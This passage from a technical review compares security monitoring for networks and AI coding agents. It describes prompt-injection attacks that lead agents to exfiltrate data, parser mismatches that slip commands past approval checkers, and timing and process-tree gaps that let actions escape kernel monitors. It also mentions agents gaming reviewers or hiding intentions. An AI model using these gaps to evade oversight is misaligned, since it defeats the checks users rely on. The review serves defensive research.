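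This works because one fact about the machine settles every later ambiguity. The urgent marker in TCP is usually similar, because the programs Handley and colleagues knew of kept the same setting for a whole connection. A monitor that follows two readings in parallel can therefore cover an ambiguity that a normalizer can't remove.

The method fails when each new packet adds a separate choice. If a sender supplies two possible letters for each of four positions, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible texts. With 20 positions there are more than a million. An attacker can easily add positions until the detector runs out of memory. Paxson called the approach "fundamentally limited" for this reason.

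### Reports from the receiving machine

The last repair gets the information from the program that handled the traffic. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Network-based Intrusion Detection with Host-based Context*, Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues connected the Apache web server to Bro, the detector now called Zeek. For each request, Apache reported the original text, how it had interpreted the web address, the file it had served and the status code it had returned. Bro could search this report for signs of an attack and compare Apache's interpretation with its own reading of the packets. A mismatch might indicate an attempted evasion or a bug in either program.

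A report from the server can resolve ambiguities that normalization and mapping cannot. Apache's settings may redirect a request to a different file, and a detector would need a copy of those settings and of the server's file system to predict the result from the traffic. The server also decrypts encrypted requests before handling them, so it can give the detector text that a passive network monitor could not read.

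The researchers ran the system for two weeks on two working web servers at the Technical University of Munich. One handled 20,000 to 30,000 requests a day and the other 5,000 to 6,000. The comparison found some mismatches, none of which mattered for security. Most came from people trying to use the server as a relay to other websites, because Apache removed part of the address in those requests and Bro kept it. The researchers also wrote rules for legitimate differences, such as Apache expanding a folder name into a page name. They were unsure whether the number of rules would stay manageable across a larger and more varied set of servers.

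In a laboratory test, sending a report added about 0.3 milliseconds to a request that otherwise took about two. The researchers then deliberately slowed Bro to test the effect of a backlog. Apache was hardly affected, because the program that sent the reports used best-effort logging, holding at most 1,000 reports and dropping the oldest when more arrived.

Reports also arrive too late to block a harmful request, though soon enough to raise an alarm. They include the server's response code, so the detector can't receive one until the server has handled the request. Someone also has to connect each program to the detector, so Dreger and colleagues concentrated on important services that run on a few machines.

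The repair's main assumption is that the endpoint's reports are accurate. A web server can accurately report the request that is about to compromise it, as long as it sends the report before the compromise. Once attackers control the server, they can change what it reports, and the detector can rely only on its own interpretation of the traffic.

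## Command approval in eight coding agents

Many coding agents check shell commands much as the 1998 detectors checked packets, by reading the input and predicting what another program will do with it. These agents could avoid much of this prediction because the harness starts the shell and controls what it receives. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested this design in eight agents and built an alternative, ShellPlan, which runs the same interpretation of a command that it approved.

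### One command, two parsers

A coding agent works in a folder of project files, its workspace, and uses shell commands to inspect and change them. Asking the user about every command would be slow, so a checker in the harness parses each command and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask. If the checker allows the command, the harness passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. All eight agents in the study worked this way: Cline, Codex CLI, Continue, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Qwen Code and Roo Code.

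Li counted 171 public advisories about ways to bypass shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and the other 58 concerned ten mainstream products. The total depends partly on how hard people looked, and an advisory doesn't show that anyone used the bypass in an attack. The security company Adversa AI also found a mismatch between filter and shell in every agent it examined except Continue, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

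Li assumes an attacker who can steer the agent into running a harmful command by writing something it will read, such as a project file, a build log or a bug report. The attacker can also plant files and settings in the workspace but doesn't control the rest of the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes a command-parsing error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let an untrusted command run without the user's confirmation. Here too, an attacker could exploit the error reliably only by getting hostile text into the material the model was reading. The agent in such an attack has no motive of its own to get past the checker and need not know that a gap exists.

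### How the checkers failed

Li's testing program, also called ParseGap, gave each command to an unmodified checker taken from the product and recorded whether the checker allowed it. Separately, the program ran the command in Bash, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container with no network connection, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. The main policy was read-only and let the agent run only listed inspection programs, with no lasting changes to files. A result counted as a violation only if the checker allowed the command and running it in Bash broke the policy, so commands that looked dangerous but did nothing weren't counted.

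The violations had 17 root causes. Fifteen were defects, and the other two were default settings that let an agent run shell commands freely when no user was present. Li sorts most of the defects by three boundaries at which a command's effect can differ from what was approved.

At the parse boundary, the checker approves a command because it divides the text into different commands or words than the shell does. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both used tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser with a defect that made a second command look like part of the first. As a result, the second command never reached Gemini CLI's rules for refusing commands or the 15 checks that Mistral Vibe's developers had written for particular programs.

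At the utility boundary, the checker and the shell parse the command the same way, but the program it starts does something the policy prohibits. Some programs for viewing files can also write files or start other programs, depending on their arguments. Li tested 55 such cases. Continue allowed nine, Mistral Vibe allowed 20, and the other six agents allowed between 39 and 47 each. A better parser of shell syntax would not have helped, because the checkers already parsed the commands correctly and lacked only information about what the arguments make each program do.

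The confinement boundary involves a second protection, the sandbox. Slides from UT Austin distinguish the sandbox, which limits what an agent can touch even when it is wrong about what it is doing, from approval, which determines when it must ask for permission. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one decision controlled both. When every part of a command matched an "allow" rule, Codex ran the command outside the sandbox, even if the user had selected read-only mode. The read-only sandbox on its own prevented lasting changes in all 55 utility cases, but Codex's checker approved 39 of them, which removed the sandbox's protection in those cases.

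Li classes this as a defect, although OpenAI had documented it. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, an "allow" rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without asking the user. A user who had read this might still have underestimated how broad a rule can be when it matches only the beginning of a command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began by starting Python, which can run almost any code.

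Two defects fell outside the three boundaries. Qwen Code's checker detected a nested command and flagged it for user approval, but a later step applied the user's "allow" rule for the outer command instead. Codex's built-in classifier of dangerous commands rated as safe 27 of 28 test commands that altered project files or Git's internal files.

Li also ran the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, telling the models which commands to run. All 16 combinations of agent and model produced prohibited effects, 14 of them with restrictive rules in place. Under those rules, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 32 of 33 trials and DeepSeek in 24 of 33. DeepSeek failed 12 times across all settings, and in nine of those it declined to use the shell. In a smaller test, Li put the instructions in a project's README file instead, and OpenCode and Roo Code each carried out some of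 the harmful actions with both models.

These trials show that the gaps exist in working products and that hostile text can reach them. Li supplied the commands, so the trials provide no evidence that an agent would look for a gap on its own.

### Which faults have fixes

Li reported the new faults to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days, until 20 February 2027, before full publication. The paper therefore withholds the details of unpatched faults, and it is unclear whether any vendor has since released a fix. Roo Code and Continue are unlikely to get one, because their maintainers archived both projects before Li reported the faults. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German trade report, advises Roo Code's remaining users to switch to a maintained tool.

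Vendors had already fixed some earlier faults. Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fix for its 2025 parsing error. On 12 September 2026, about a month before the public advisory, Mistral fixed a fault that let a hidden command through Vibe's check. Li then found a different way to get a command past the check in a later version. Vendors can keep fixing such faults one at a time, but as long as two parsers read the same text, they may still interpret some of it differently.

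### Running only the approved interpretation

ShellPlan removes the shell's parsing step. A related design from 2001, the traffic normalizer, rewrote ambiguous input, but the endpoint still parsed it.

ShellPlan first compiles the command text into a plan, a data structure that lists the programs to run, the words to pass to each one, any variable settings, any input and output files, and how the programs are connected. The plan is typed, so each item has a fixed role and an output file can't later turn into another command. Each program's name must appear literally in the text, so it can't depend on a value known only when the command runs. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash and escalates any command that uses other features to the user.

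It then checks every program in the plan, including any nested inside another program's arguments. The policy must permit the program, and the program's arguments must match a specification of the options and number of files it may receive. ShellPlan has specifications for 20 core utilities. Mistral Vibe's checks listed dangerous arguments, so any that the developers overlooked could get through. Because ShellPlan lists acceptable arguments, an oversight leads to an unnecessary request for approval. An early prototype that Li tried without these specifications still allowed 32 of the 55 utility attacks, so parsing the command once was not enough.

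Git, the program that records changes to code, needs an additional check because settings stored with a project can make an ordinary Git command start other programs. ShellPlan reads these settings before it runs Git and proceeds only if all of them are on an approved list.

Some words in a command remain unknown until it runs, such as a variable's value or the names of files that match a pattern. ShellPlan works these out itself, checks the completed arguments again, and then has the kernel start the program with exactly those arguments. It also rechecks an output file's path when opening it, since files can change after approval. It never alters the sandbox, so approving a command can't weaken confinement.

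The principle is to execute only the interpretation that the check approved. Suppose someone hides a second command behind a harmless one. If ShellPlan's parser finds both commands, the policy applies to both. If a bug makes the parser miss the hidden one, the plan contains only the harmless command, and ShellPlan runs only what is in the plan. The user may still get the wrong result. In the usual design, the same bug would let the shell run the hidden command unchecked.

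### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem concerns the programs that ShellPlan itself starts. If ShellPlan can't compile a command, or the policy rejects the plan, no part of the command runs and ShellPlan opens none of the command's input or output files. If the policy accepts the plan, ShellPlan starts only programs that appear in it and have passed the final check, apart from a few fixed read-only probes, such as the one that reads Git's settings. No part of the original text reaches a shell.

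The proof is by induction on the depth of the plan. A command nested inside another forms a smaller plan. The guarantee holds for a plan if it holds for every smaller plan inside it and ShellPlan starts programs only after the required checks.

This theorem applies under any policy, but it doesn't limit what a program does after it starts. For instance, if a developer permits a program that runs a project's tests, that program can execute whatever code the tests contain.

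The effect-containment theorem covers later behaviour if every program in the plan has a specification. Every resulting process must then be a program in the plan, a probe, or a helper required by the computer's trusted settings. Apart from what those helpers write, only three kinds of file can change: output files approved under the policy, temporary files from a sorting program, and the index that Git refreshes when it reports on a project's state.

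The theorem assumes that programs and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy, as are the environment variables ShellPlan inherits. It also assumes that each program follows its specification. Given approved arguments, a program must interpret its options the way ShellPlan does, write no other files and start no untrusted helpers.

The assumption about program behaviour deserves more scrutiny, because a program still parses its own arguments after ShellPlan has checked them, and a parsing gap could return there. Li tested whether ShellPlan and the programs agreed on which of 1,213 options use the next word as a value, and found no disagreements, down from nine in an earlier round. In 765 runs covering all 85 approved Git settings, no programs launched unexpectedly. These results apply to the program versions tested. An update could make a specification wrong, much as operating-system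 updates made the network detectors' profiles wrong, so someone would have to keep repeating the tests.

The software also has to match the formal model. Audits of two earlier versions found 33 root causes of error, 14 of which affected security. All 21 new attacks on the final version failed when the agent had no permission to write to the workspace.

### Blocked attacks and lost work

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands in Li's six collections. Many of the commands were variants of the same faults, and Li designed both the tests and the defence, so the total overstates the independent evidence. ShellPlan also admitted none of 207 active attacks from separate testing in which several models searched for weaknesses.

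A gate could block every attack by refusing every command. Li therefore also tested 161 harmless read-only commands, which a gate should approve, and 316 commands that did more than read, which a read-only gate should not approve. The table compares these results with those for two of the attack collections.

| Gate | Attacks from advisories allowed (of 33) | Utility attacks allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands escalated (of 161) | Commands beyond read-only allowed (of 316) |
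|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 21 | 44 | 0 | 219 |
| Qwen Code | 21 | 47 | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 17 | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 10 | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 41 | 4 | 48 |
| Codex CLI | 7 | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 4 | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Continue | 2 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

(Cline's last two figures come from its standard check, which Li could not match to the read-only policy.)

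Among the existing products, the stricter checkers tended to interrupt users more often. Codex, for example, analyses a command's parts separately only if the command consists of plain words and a few simple connectors. OpenAI says Codex does not try to interpret anything more complex. ShellPlan escalated fewer harmless commands than Codex, Mistral Vibe or Continue because it parses more shell syntax and uses more information about each program's arguments.

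Interruptions can also reduce security. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI describe how frustrated users turn off the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. A better gate can't correct a rule that permits too much, so an agent's owner has to treat unnecessary questions as a security risk as well as an inconvenience.

Li measured the effect on complete tasks by running ten models through nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones. The attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with no gate and in 56 with Roo Code's gate. When a separate language model judged each command, six attacks succeeded. None succeeded with ShellPlan, although with 90 runs a true success rate of up to about 4% is still plausible. ShellPlan added a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, compared with about six seconds for the language model judge.

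The models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, 87 with the model as judge and 93 with no gate. Most of the drop from 93 to 74 came from the four smaller models, which completed 33 of their 40 tasks with no gate and 18 with ShellPlan. The six most capable models fell only from 60 to 56. When ShellPlan rejected a command, these models usually found another way to do the work.

The test probably made the loss larger than it would be in supervised use. Escalated commands failed because nobody was available to approve them, and Li had designed 40 of the 100 harmless runs to request shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The models still completed 25 of those 40, often by rewriting the command. On the six ordinary development tasks, the most capable models finished all 36 runs with or without ShellPlan.

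### Limits in real sessions

Li also set measurements and predictions in advance, then replayed 60 recorded agent sessions from 24 software projects. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software-repair tasks, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75%. In 12 sessions with another agent, OpenHands, it admitted none of 108. Every OpenHands command began by changing the working folder, which affects the meaning of everything that follows, and ShellPlan doesn't track that change. This limitation and one missing specification for a simple text program caused almost 90% of the unnecessary escalations.

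These limits look fixable. Li proposes tracking the working folder and adding the missing specification, but each addition would require ShellPlan to model more behaviour correctly.

Writing files is harder. Even when writing to the workspace was permitted, ShellPlan allowed only two to four of 20 ordinary changes that agents might make through shell commands, depending on the policy. A coding agent can often use a separate editing tool instead, but the owner then needs another check for that tool. ShellPlan also failed to recognise one unusual arrangement of Git's internal files and allowed writes to some of them. In a follow-up test of 52 commands, Bash ran planted code on 20, but ShellPlan's other checks prevented this every time.

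Replacing the shell can also change what a harmless command does. ShellPlan's results matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons from the SWE-bench sessions, but in a separate collection of commands it once produced incomplete output because it connected a nested command's input differently. ShellPlan ran the interpretation that had been approved, but Bash would have run the command differently. This is a reliability fault, and an agent that trusted the output could make a mistake later.

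A command gate also can't check actions that never pass through it. Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex, and ShellPlan stopped all five read-only attacks that had worked on Codex alone. But before the model had done anything, Codex's startup process ran Git, which started a program specified in the project's settings, and that program ran outside the sandbox. Li prevented this with a separate change to how Codex started.

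### Other ways to connect approval and execution

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, developed a related gate that judges a structured description of an action, including the operation, its arguments and the actual files involved. An approval produces a single-use credential for that exact action. The credential fails if someone changes the arguments or substitutes a different file. This links the approval to the action without requiring the gate to run the command.

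In Jing's tests on 65 commands, the gate reduced harmful escapes from 25 to none without blocking any harmless commands. Like ShellPlan, it can't carry a change made by one statement over to the next, and it can't detect effects outside the file system. To check the tests themselves, Jing deliberately introduced 50 faults into the gate's decision rules. The tests detected 46, and three of the four misses exposed cases that the tests didn't cover.

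Another design keeps the shell but moves the check later. Socket's *@openai/codex-shell-tool-mcp* describes an experimental OpenAI package with a modified Bash that requests permission each time it is about to start a program. By then Bash has already interpreted the command, so the checker does not have to predict how the shell will parse it. The checker receives the program's full path but must still account for what the program will do with its arguments, and an "allow" rule still takes the program out of the sandbox. Li's study did not test this package.

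A model can also review requests that fixed rules can't settle. Trębacz and colleagues describe a system that runs most actions inside a sandbox and uses a separate model to decide whether the agent may act outside it. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal use. In constructed tests, it refused 99.3% of selected attacks through hostile text and 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped while pursuing a legitimate task. The sample measures how often the reviewer gets in the way of work, and the tests measure how well it blocks unsafe actions, so the figures don't give a rate of harmful actions in ordinary use.

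Trębacz and colleagues also discuss an agent's incentives, which Li's threat model leaves out. Training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval request as another obstacle, so OpenAI looks for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a session after repeated refusals. The researchers warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't be relied on to protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check. ShellPlan would still ensure that an approved command ran as approved, but it couldn't determine why the agent wanted to run it.

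## AgentSight and the timing of kernel-level monitoring

AgentSight monitors an agent from outside the agent's own code, so unlike a command gate such as ShellPlan, it doesn't depend on the harness to pass actions to it. Zheng and colleagues built it to link a model's requests to what the computer then did. They claim that nothing the agent does to the system "goes unobserved" because AgentSight's probes work in the kernel. Research on system-call monitors going back to 2003 gives several reasons to doubt this.

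### What AgentSight records

AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any it can't verify as safe. An administrator can therefore add monitoring without changing the kernel or the agent.

One set of AgentSight's probes captures the agent's conversation with the model. These probes attach to the functions that send and receive data in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, because a monitor on the network would capture only encrypted data. They copy each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption. AgentSight then joins responses that arrive in pieces.

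Another set of probes captures system activity, including new processes, opened files and network connections. Most activity on a computer has nothing to do with the agent, so AgentSight keeps a tree of processes that starts with the agent and grows as it or its descendants start new ones. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree, which keeps the volume manageable and reduces the risk of losing events.

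### Linking a response to its effects

AgentSight uses three signals to link a model's response to later system activity. The first is process lineage, or whether the process responsible descends from the agent. The second is timing, or whether the activity occurs within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response. The third is whether the response matches the arguments of a system call, such as by containing the same filename or web address. If a model asks to read config.txt and a descendant of the agent opens config.txt 200 milliseconds later, all three signals are present.

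A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, then reads the linked events and returns a written explanation and a confidence score. The agent doesn't wait for this analysis, so AgentSight is a passive monitor.

Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish" cause and effect. This claim is too strong, because two tool calls made in quick succession may mention the same file. Bao, Liu and colleagues point out in *AgentLoupe* (2026) that similar text can only suggest that two events involve the same resource.

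### Three case studies and the cost of monitoring

In the first case study, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, which it followed, sending the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task. By then the trace already included the file transfer, so the alert could help an investigator but couldn't have prevented the leak.

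The other two cases involved wasted work. A research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In a team of six coding agents, AgentSight's trace of 3,153 events showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because they needed the same locked files.

These cases show that the linked record can be useful, but they don't give a detection rate. Zheng and colleagues report no count of missed attacks or false alarms. None of the agents was trying to avoid AgentSight, and the one in the first case was following hostile text.

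Zheng and colleagues report that AgentSight's overhead averaged less than 3% over three tasks, two of which exceeded that figure. Bao and colleagues later measured AgentSight as a baseline for their own tool, using similar tasks and a newer version of Claude Code.

| Task | Added time, Zheng and colleagues (3 runs) | Added time, Bao and colleagues (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
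| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9% overhead, although individual tasks differ. Some of the variation probably comes from the agents, since a model may take more turns in one run than in another. The 4.9% overhead added 1.1 seconds to a task that took 22.5 seconds without AgentSight. The overhead seems low enough for everyday use, but the tests are too small to rank the tasks by it.

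### Actions outside the process tree

The filter that keeps AgentSight's overhead low also limits what it can record. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler then runs the script, and because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, AgentSight's filter discards the resulting events. Even if AgentSight kept them, an hour's delay is far outside its time window.

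This problem is older than AI agents. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel drew on work on Janus, a tool that confined untrusted programs by checking their system calls. One lesson was that monitors often cover direct access to a file but miss indirect access, such as through another process that unintentionally provides it.

Bao and colleagues' own tool, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any process that results, then to any file that process writes, and later to any process that opens the file. In their test, AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script back to the exchange that produced it. It also linked an instruction one agent had left in a file to a later session in which another agent followed it. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would miss these two cases, but they didn't run it on them.

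Labels can also spread too far. If every process that opens a labelled file gets the label, much of the computer's activity may eventually appear to come from the agent. AgentLoupe has rules to limit this, including a new label for each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it creates false links or misses real ones. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time, depending on the task.

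*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for a narrower purpose. Its monitor follows processes and ordinary files, but doesn't interpret prompts or infer the agent's intent. It links a file to a process only after a read or write succeeds, so a refused attempt doesn't create a false connection. Because Cui and colleagues state this scope explicitly, their claim is easier to check than a promise to observe everything. They also note that AgentSight's design doesn't specify how to follow a file to a later, unrelated reader, though it could be extended to do so.

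### Two copies of one argument

Even when a monitor covers the right process, it may record the wrong action. A program makes a system call by giving the kernel a number that identifies the call, along with some arguments. The program passes simple values directly, but for a longer value, such as a file path, it passes only the address in its memory where the text is stored. The kernel copies the text from that address when it needs it.

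A monitor that examines the call at the start copies the text before the kernel does. If another part of the program changes the text in memory between the two copies, the kernel acts on the new text while the monitor has only the old text. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) showed how common the fault was. A system call wrapper is code that runs before or after the kernel handles a call, usually to check or log it. Watson bypassed protections in three wrapper systems: the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, Systrace and CerbNG. He tested some of the 23 Unix wrappers supplied with the Toolkit, inspected the rest, and found at least one timing fault in 16 of them. The wrappers without such faults included one that only counted calls and one that relied on the kernel's own record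 of a process's privileges, neither of which needed a separate copy of text that the program could change.

Some of the faults affected records rather than permissions, and Watson called these "time-of-audit-to-time-of-use" faults. One appeared in a pre-release version of Sudo, a program that lets users run commands with another user's privileges. Sudo's monitoring mode was supposed to log each command, but Watson made it log a different command from the one that ran. Checking that such a log is complete and unaltered would not reveal the fault, because an entry can be wrong from the moment it is written.

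A path can also lead to a different file while its text stays the same, for example if another process replaces a folder or redirects a link after the monitor's check. Watson calls these faults "semantic" and those in which the text itself changes "syntactic". A monitor that prevents only changes to the text will still miss the semantic faults.

Garfinkel thought that passive monitoring was harder than sandboxing in some ways. A sandbox can refuse any call whose effect would be hard to interpret, and overload is not a concern. A passive monitor like AgentSight has to interpret whatever the program does and keep up with it.

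### Checking the value the kernel will use

The fix is to check the value the kernel will use, at the point where the kernel uses it. Janus did this for arguments by copying them into protected kernel memory when a system call began. Both the Janus checker and the kernel then used that copy, so a later change in the program's memory had no effect. This took about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel module.

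Janus applied the same idea to file paths. Its developers first wrote their own code to work out which file a path referred to, but they overlooked several special cases. They then had the kernel do this, using its existing code and the monitored program's own view of the file system. Janus also kept a separate record of the program's network connections, but the developers had overlooked a call that could make this record wrong, and nobody noticed for several years. They fixed this too by getting the information directly from the kernel. Garfinkel advised against duplicating the operating system's information or behaviour, because the copy may differ from the original or become outdated.

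A protected copy of the path doesn't stop someone from changing what the path refers to. To fix that, developers have to put the check inside the kernel, next to the operation it controls. The kernel can then lock the object while it checks and uses it, preventing changes in between. Linux Security Modules provides hooks in the kernel where developers can add such checks. Watson recommended this approach but warned that it doesn't remove every timing fault, because developers still have to use the locks correctly.

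Watson also examined attempts to make wrappers safer. One made the memory holding the arguments read-only during a call, but this could disrupt legitimate programs that stored other data in the same area. CerbNG used such protections, and Watson found several faults in them. In a summary of the work, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007), Watson concluded that "system call wrappers are a bad idea" unless someone redesigns the operating system to deliver all of a call's arguments together.

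ShellPlan follows a similar principle for shell commands, but a kernel check can also lock the file or other object involved.

### The same fault in newer tracers

These faults reappeared in tools built with eBPF. *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs* (Dileo, 2021) describes problems found while reviewing tracing tools for the security company NCC Group. Its main example is Tracee, an open-source security monitor from Aqua Security.

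Tracee usually read a system call's arguments when the call ended. This avoided some failures, but Dileo warned that it left more time for the arguments to change during a slow call. A successful call to start a new program doesn't return to the old one, so Tracee had to read those arguments when the call began. In one of Dileo's tests, the resulting entries had empty argument lists. A different hook, which Aqua Security had added in version 0.6.0, recorded the arguments after the kernel had copied them.

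Earlier versions of Tracee also started following new processes too late. They waited for the call that created a process to return, but the process can begin work before then. According to Dileo, a tracer that waits this way will miss some of the process's first actions more than 99% of the time. These versions also failed to follow processes created with a newer system call. Version 0.5.4 fixed both problems by using an event that occurs just before the new process starts.

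Dileo recommends reading system call arguments inside the kernel, after it has copied them. This isn't always possible, because some system calls have no suitable hook, or have one that doesn't provide every argument. Linux's older audit system places its logging code carefully within the kernel to avoid the problem, but Dileo says it adds more than 245% overhead to system calls. That figure can't be compared directly with AgentSight's 2.9%, which is measured against a total run time that includes waiting for the agent's model.

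AgentSight follows some of this advice by using a kernel event that Dileo recommends for detecting program starts. For actions such as opening files and connecting to networks, however, Zheng and colleagues describe probes on the system calls themselves. They don't specify when these probes copy the arguments or how they would handle later changes to them. This doesn't show that AgentSight has the fault, but the claim that nothing goes unobserved needs tests of those probes, including with a program that changes its arguments.

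None of this research shows an AI agent using a timing fault to avoid a monitor. Watson and Dileo knew how the tools worked and could compare what the tools recorded with what had happened. An agent monitored by AgentSight would normally have no access to AgentSight's record, so it couldn't make that comparison.

### From recording to enforcing

Stopping an action requires more than an accurate trace. *ContractWarden* (2026) explains that Linux security hooks let an eBPF program deny an operation before it proceeds. To enforce rules this way, a builder must decide which actions to forbid and ensure that every relevant operation reaches a check.

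*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes much more pessimistic assumptions than Zheng and colleagues do. It assumes that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks against any security mechanism, and that hostile material will eventually turn the agent malicious. ClawLess therefore limits what the agent can do, whatever its reasons.

Its rules assign permissions to three scopes: the monitor, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. If P(e, S) is the set of permissions that scope S has over an item e, such as a file, the basic rule is:

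P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

Under ClawLess, a script can never have more access to a file than the agent that runs it. Other rules depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, once an agent has read a sensitive file, ClawLess forbids it from sending data over outgoing connections. A fixed rule would have to ban either the file or the connections from the start. ClawLess also has a permission that lets an agent refer to a password without reading it.

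A program called a solver checks whether a proposed configuration satisfies these rules, and ClawLess translates the result into restrictions on system calls. The agent runs on gVisor, a program that handles most of the agent's system calls in place of the computer's main kernel. Lu and colleagues describe the policies as "formally verified", but the solver checks only the configuration, not the software that enforces it. They assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no software or hardware is free of them.

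ClawLess also has a timing problem, because it checks each system call as it begins, which is when Watson's wrappers made their early copies of the arguments. Its example check for reading a file also looks up the file's path in a separate table, and Garfinkel warned that such records can become wrong. A user-space kernel could avoid these faults by checking the same copy of the arguments it uses to carry out the call. Lu and colleagues don't explain whether ClawLess does this, or how a failed check stops the call. They also report no tests or measurements to show how well the design works.

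Even reliable kernel enforcement can't determine whether an action is appropriate. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, recommends kernel controls as a backstop to other checks. The kernel can block a forbidden address or file, but it has no access to the user's request. The specification adds that kernel controls can't detect when a combination of actions breaks a policy. That seems too broad, since ClawLess's rule about sensitive files covers a combination that someone specified in advance. The claim is more convincing for actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them.

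### When the world changes after an agent's check

Agents, too, can act on outdated information. For example, an agent might see on a calendar that a room is free at three o'clock, then try to book it after someone else has taken it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for studying this problem.

The researchers started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed tasks about hostile instructions and tasks that needed only one tool call, since a gap requires both a check and a later action. They labelled 56 of the remaining 66 tasks as potentially vulnerable, meaning that a change between two steps could invalidate the agent's assumption, not that anyone had attacked the agent.

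Lilienthal and Hong tested three countermeasures:

- **Prompt rewriting** changed the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between checking and acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring** used GPT-4o to list pairs of tools that might create a gap, then looked for those pairs while the agent worked. It detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
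- **Tool fusing** combined two tool calls into one operation, so the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in use, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. Over 66 tasks, this is a difference of about three, which is weak evidence of a general improvement. The shorter gap is a clearer result, though a change can still occur in 0.07 seconds. Fusing the calls would remove the fault completely only if the service also prevented changes during the combined operation.

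These results don't measure how often an agent could evade a monitor. In TOCTOU-Bench, the agent makes a check and something outside the agent then changes, leaving the agent with outdated information. The agent has no reason to want this gap, and a monitor could record both of the agent's tool calls correctly and in the right order. In Watson's tests, by contrast, the monitored program caused the change, and the monitor's record was wrong. Fusing an agent's tools would not correct that record.

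The agent's version of the problem also occurs outside this benchmark. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found two about it. One tested ten open-source web-browsing agents and found that the problem was common, because a page can change after an agent plans its next click. Rashidi traces such problems to a broader design error, in which software checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely.

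Rashidi also describes a related timing fault in Claude Code. When a user opened a project, versions before 1.0.111 could run its code before the user had agreed to trust it. The danger came from whoever had written the project, not from the agent.

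## Kernel audit logs under heavy load

A kernel monitor can copy the right arguments at the right moment and still lose the event before it is written to disk. Programs produce events in bursts, which can arrive faster than the logging software can store them. The network detectors of 1998 lost packets for a similar reason.

### From a system call to the disk

In Linux Audit, the standard logging system on Linux, the kernel creates an entry whenever a program makes a system call that matches the administrator's rules, and puts the entry in a queue in memory. A background program called the audit daemon takes entries from the queue and writes them to a file.

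Audit entries can be lost at several points. According to the Linux manual page *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* (Grubb, 2006), the kernel's queue holds 64 events by default, and bursts of activity can overrun it. The daemon also passes events to other programs through a second queue, which holds 2,000 by default according to *auditd.conf(5)*. Even entries the daemon has written may be lost in a crash, because by default it forces them onto the disk in batches and they stay in memory until then.

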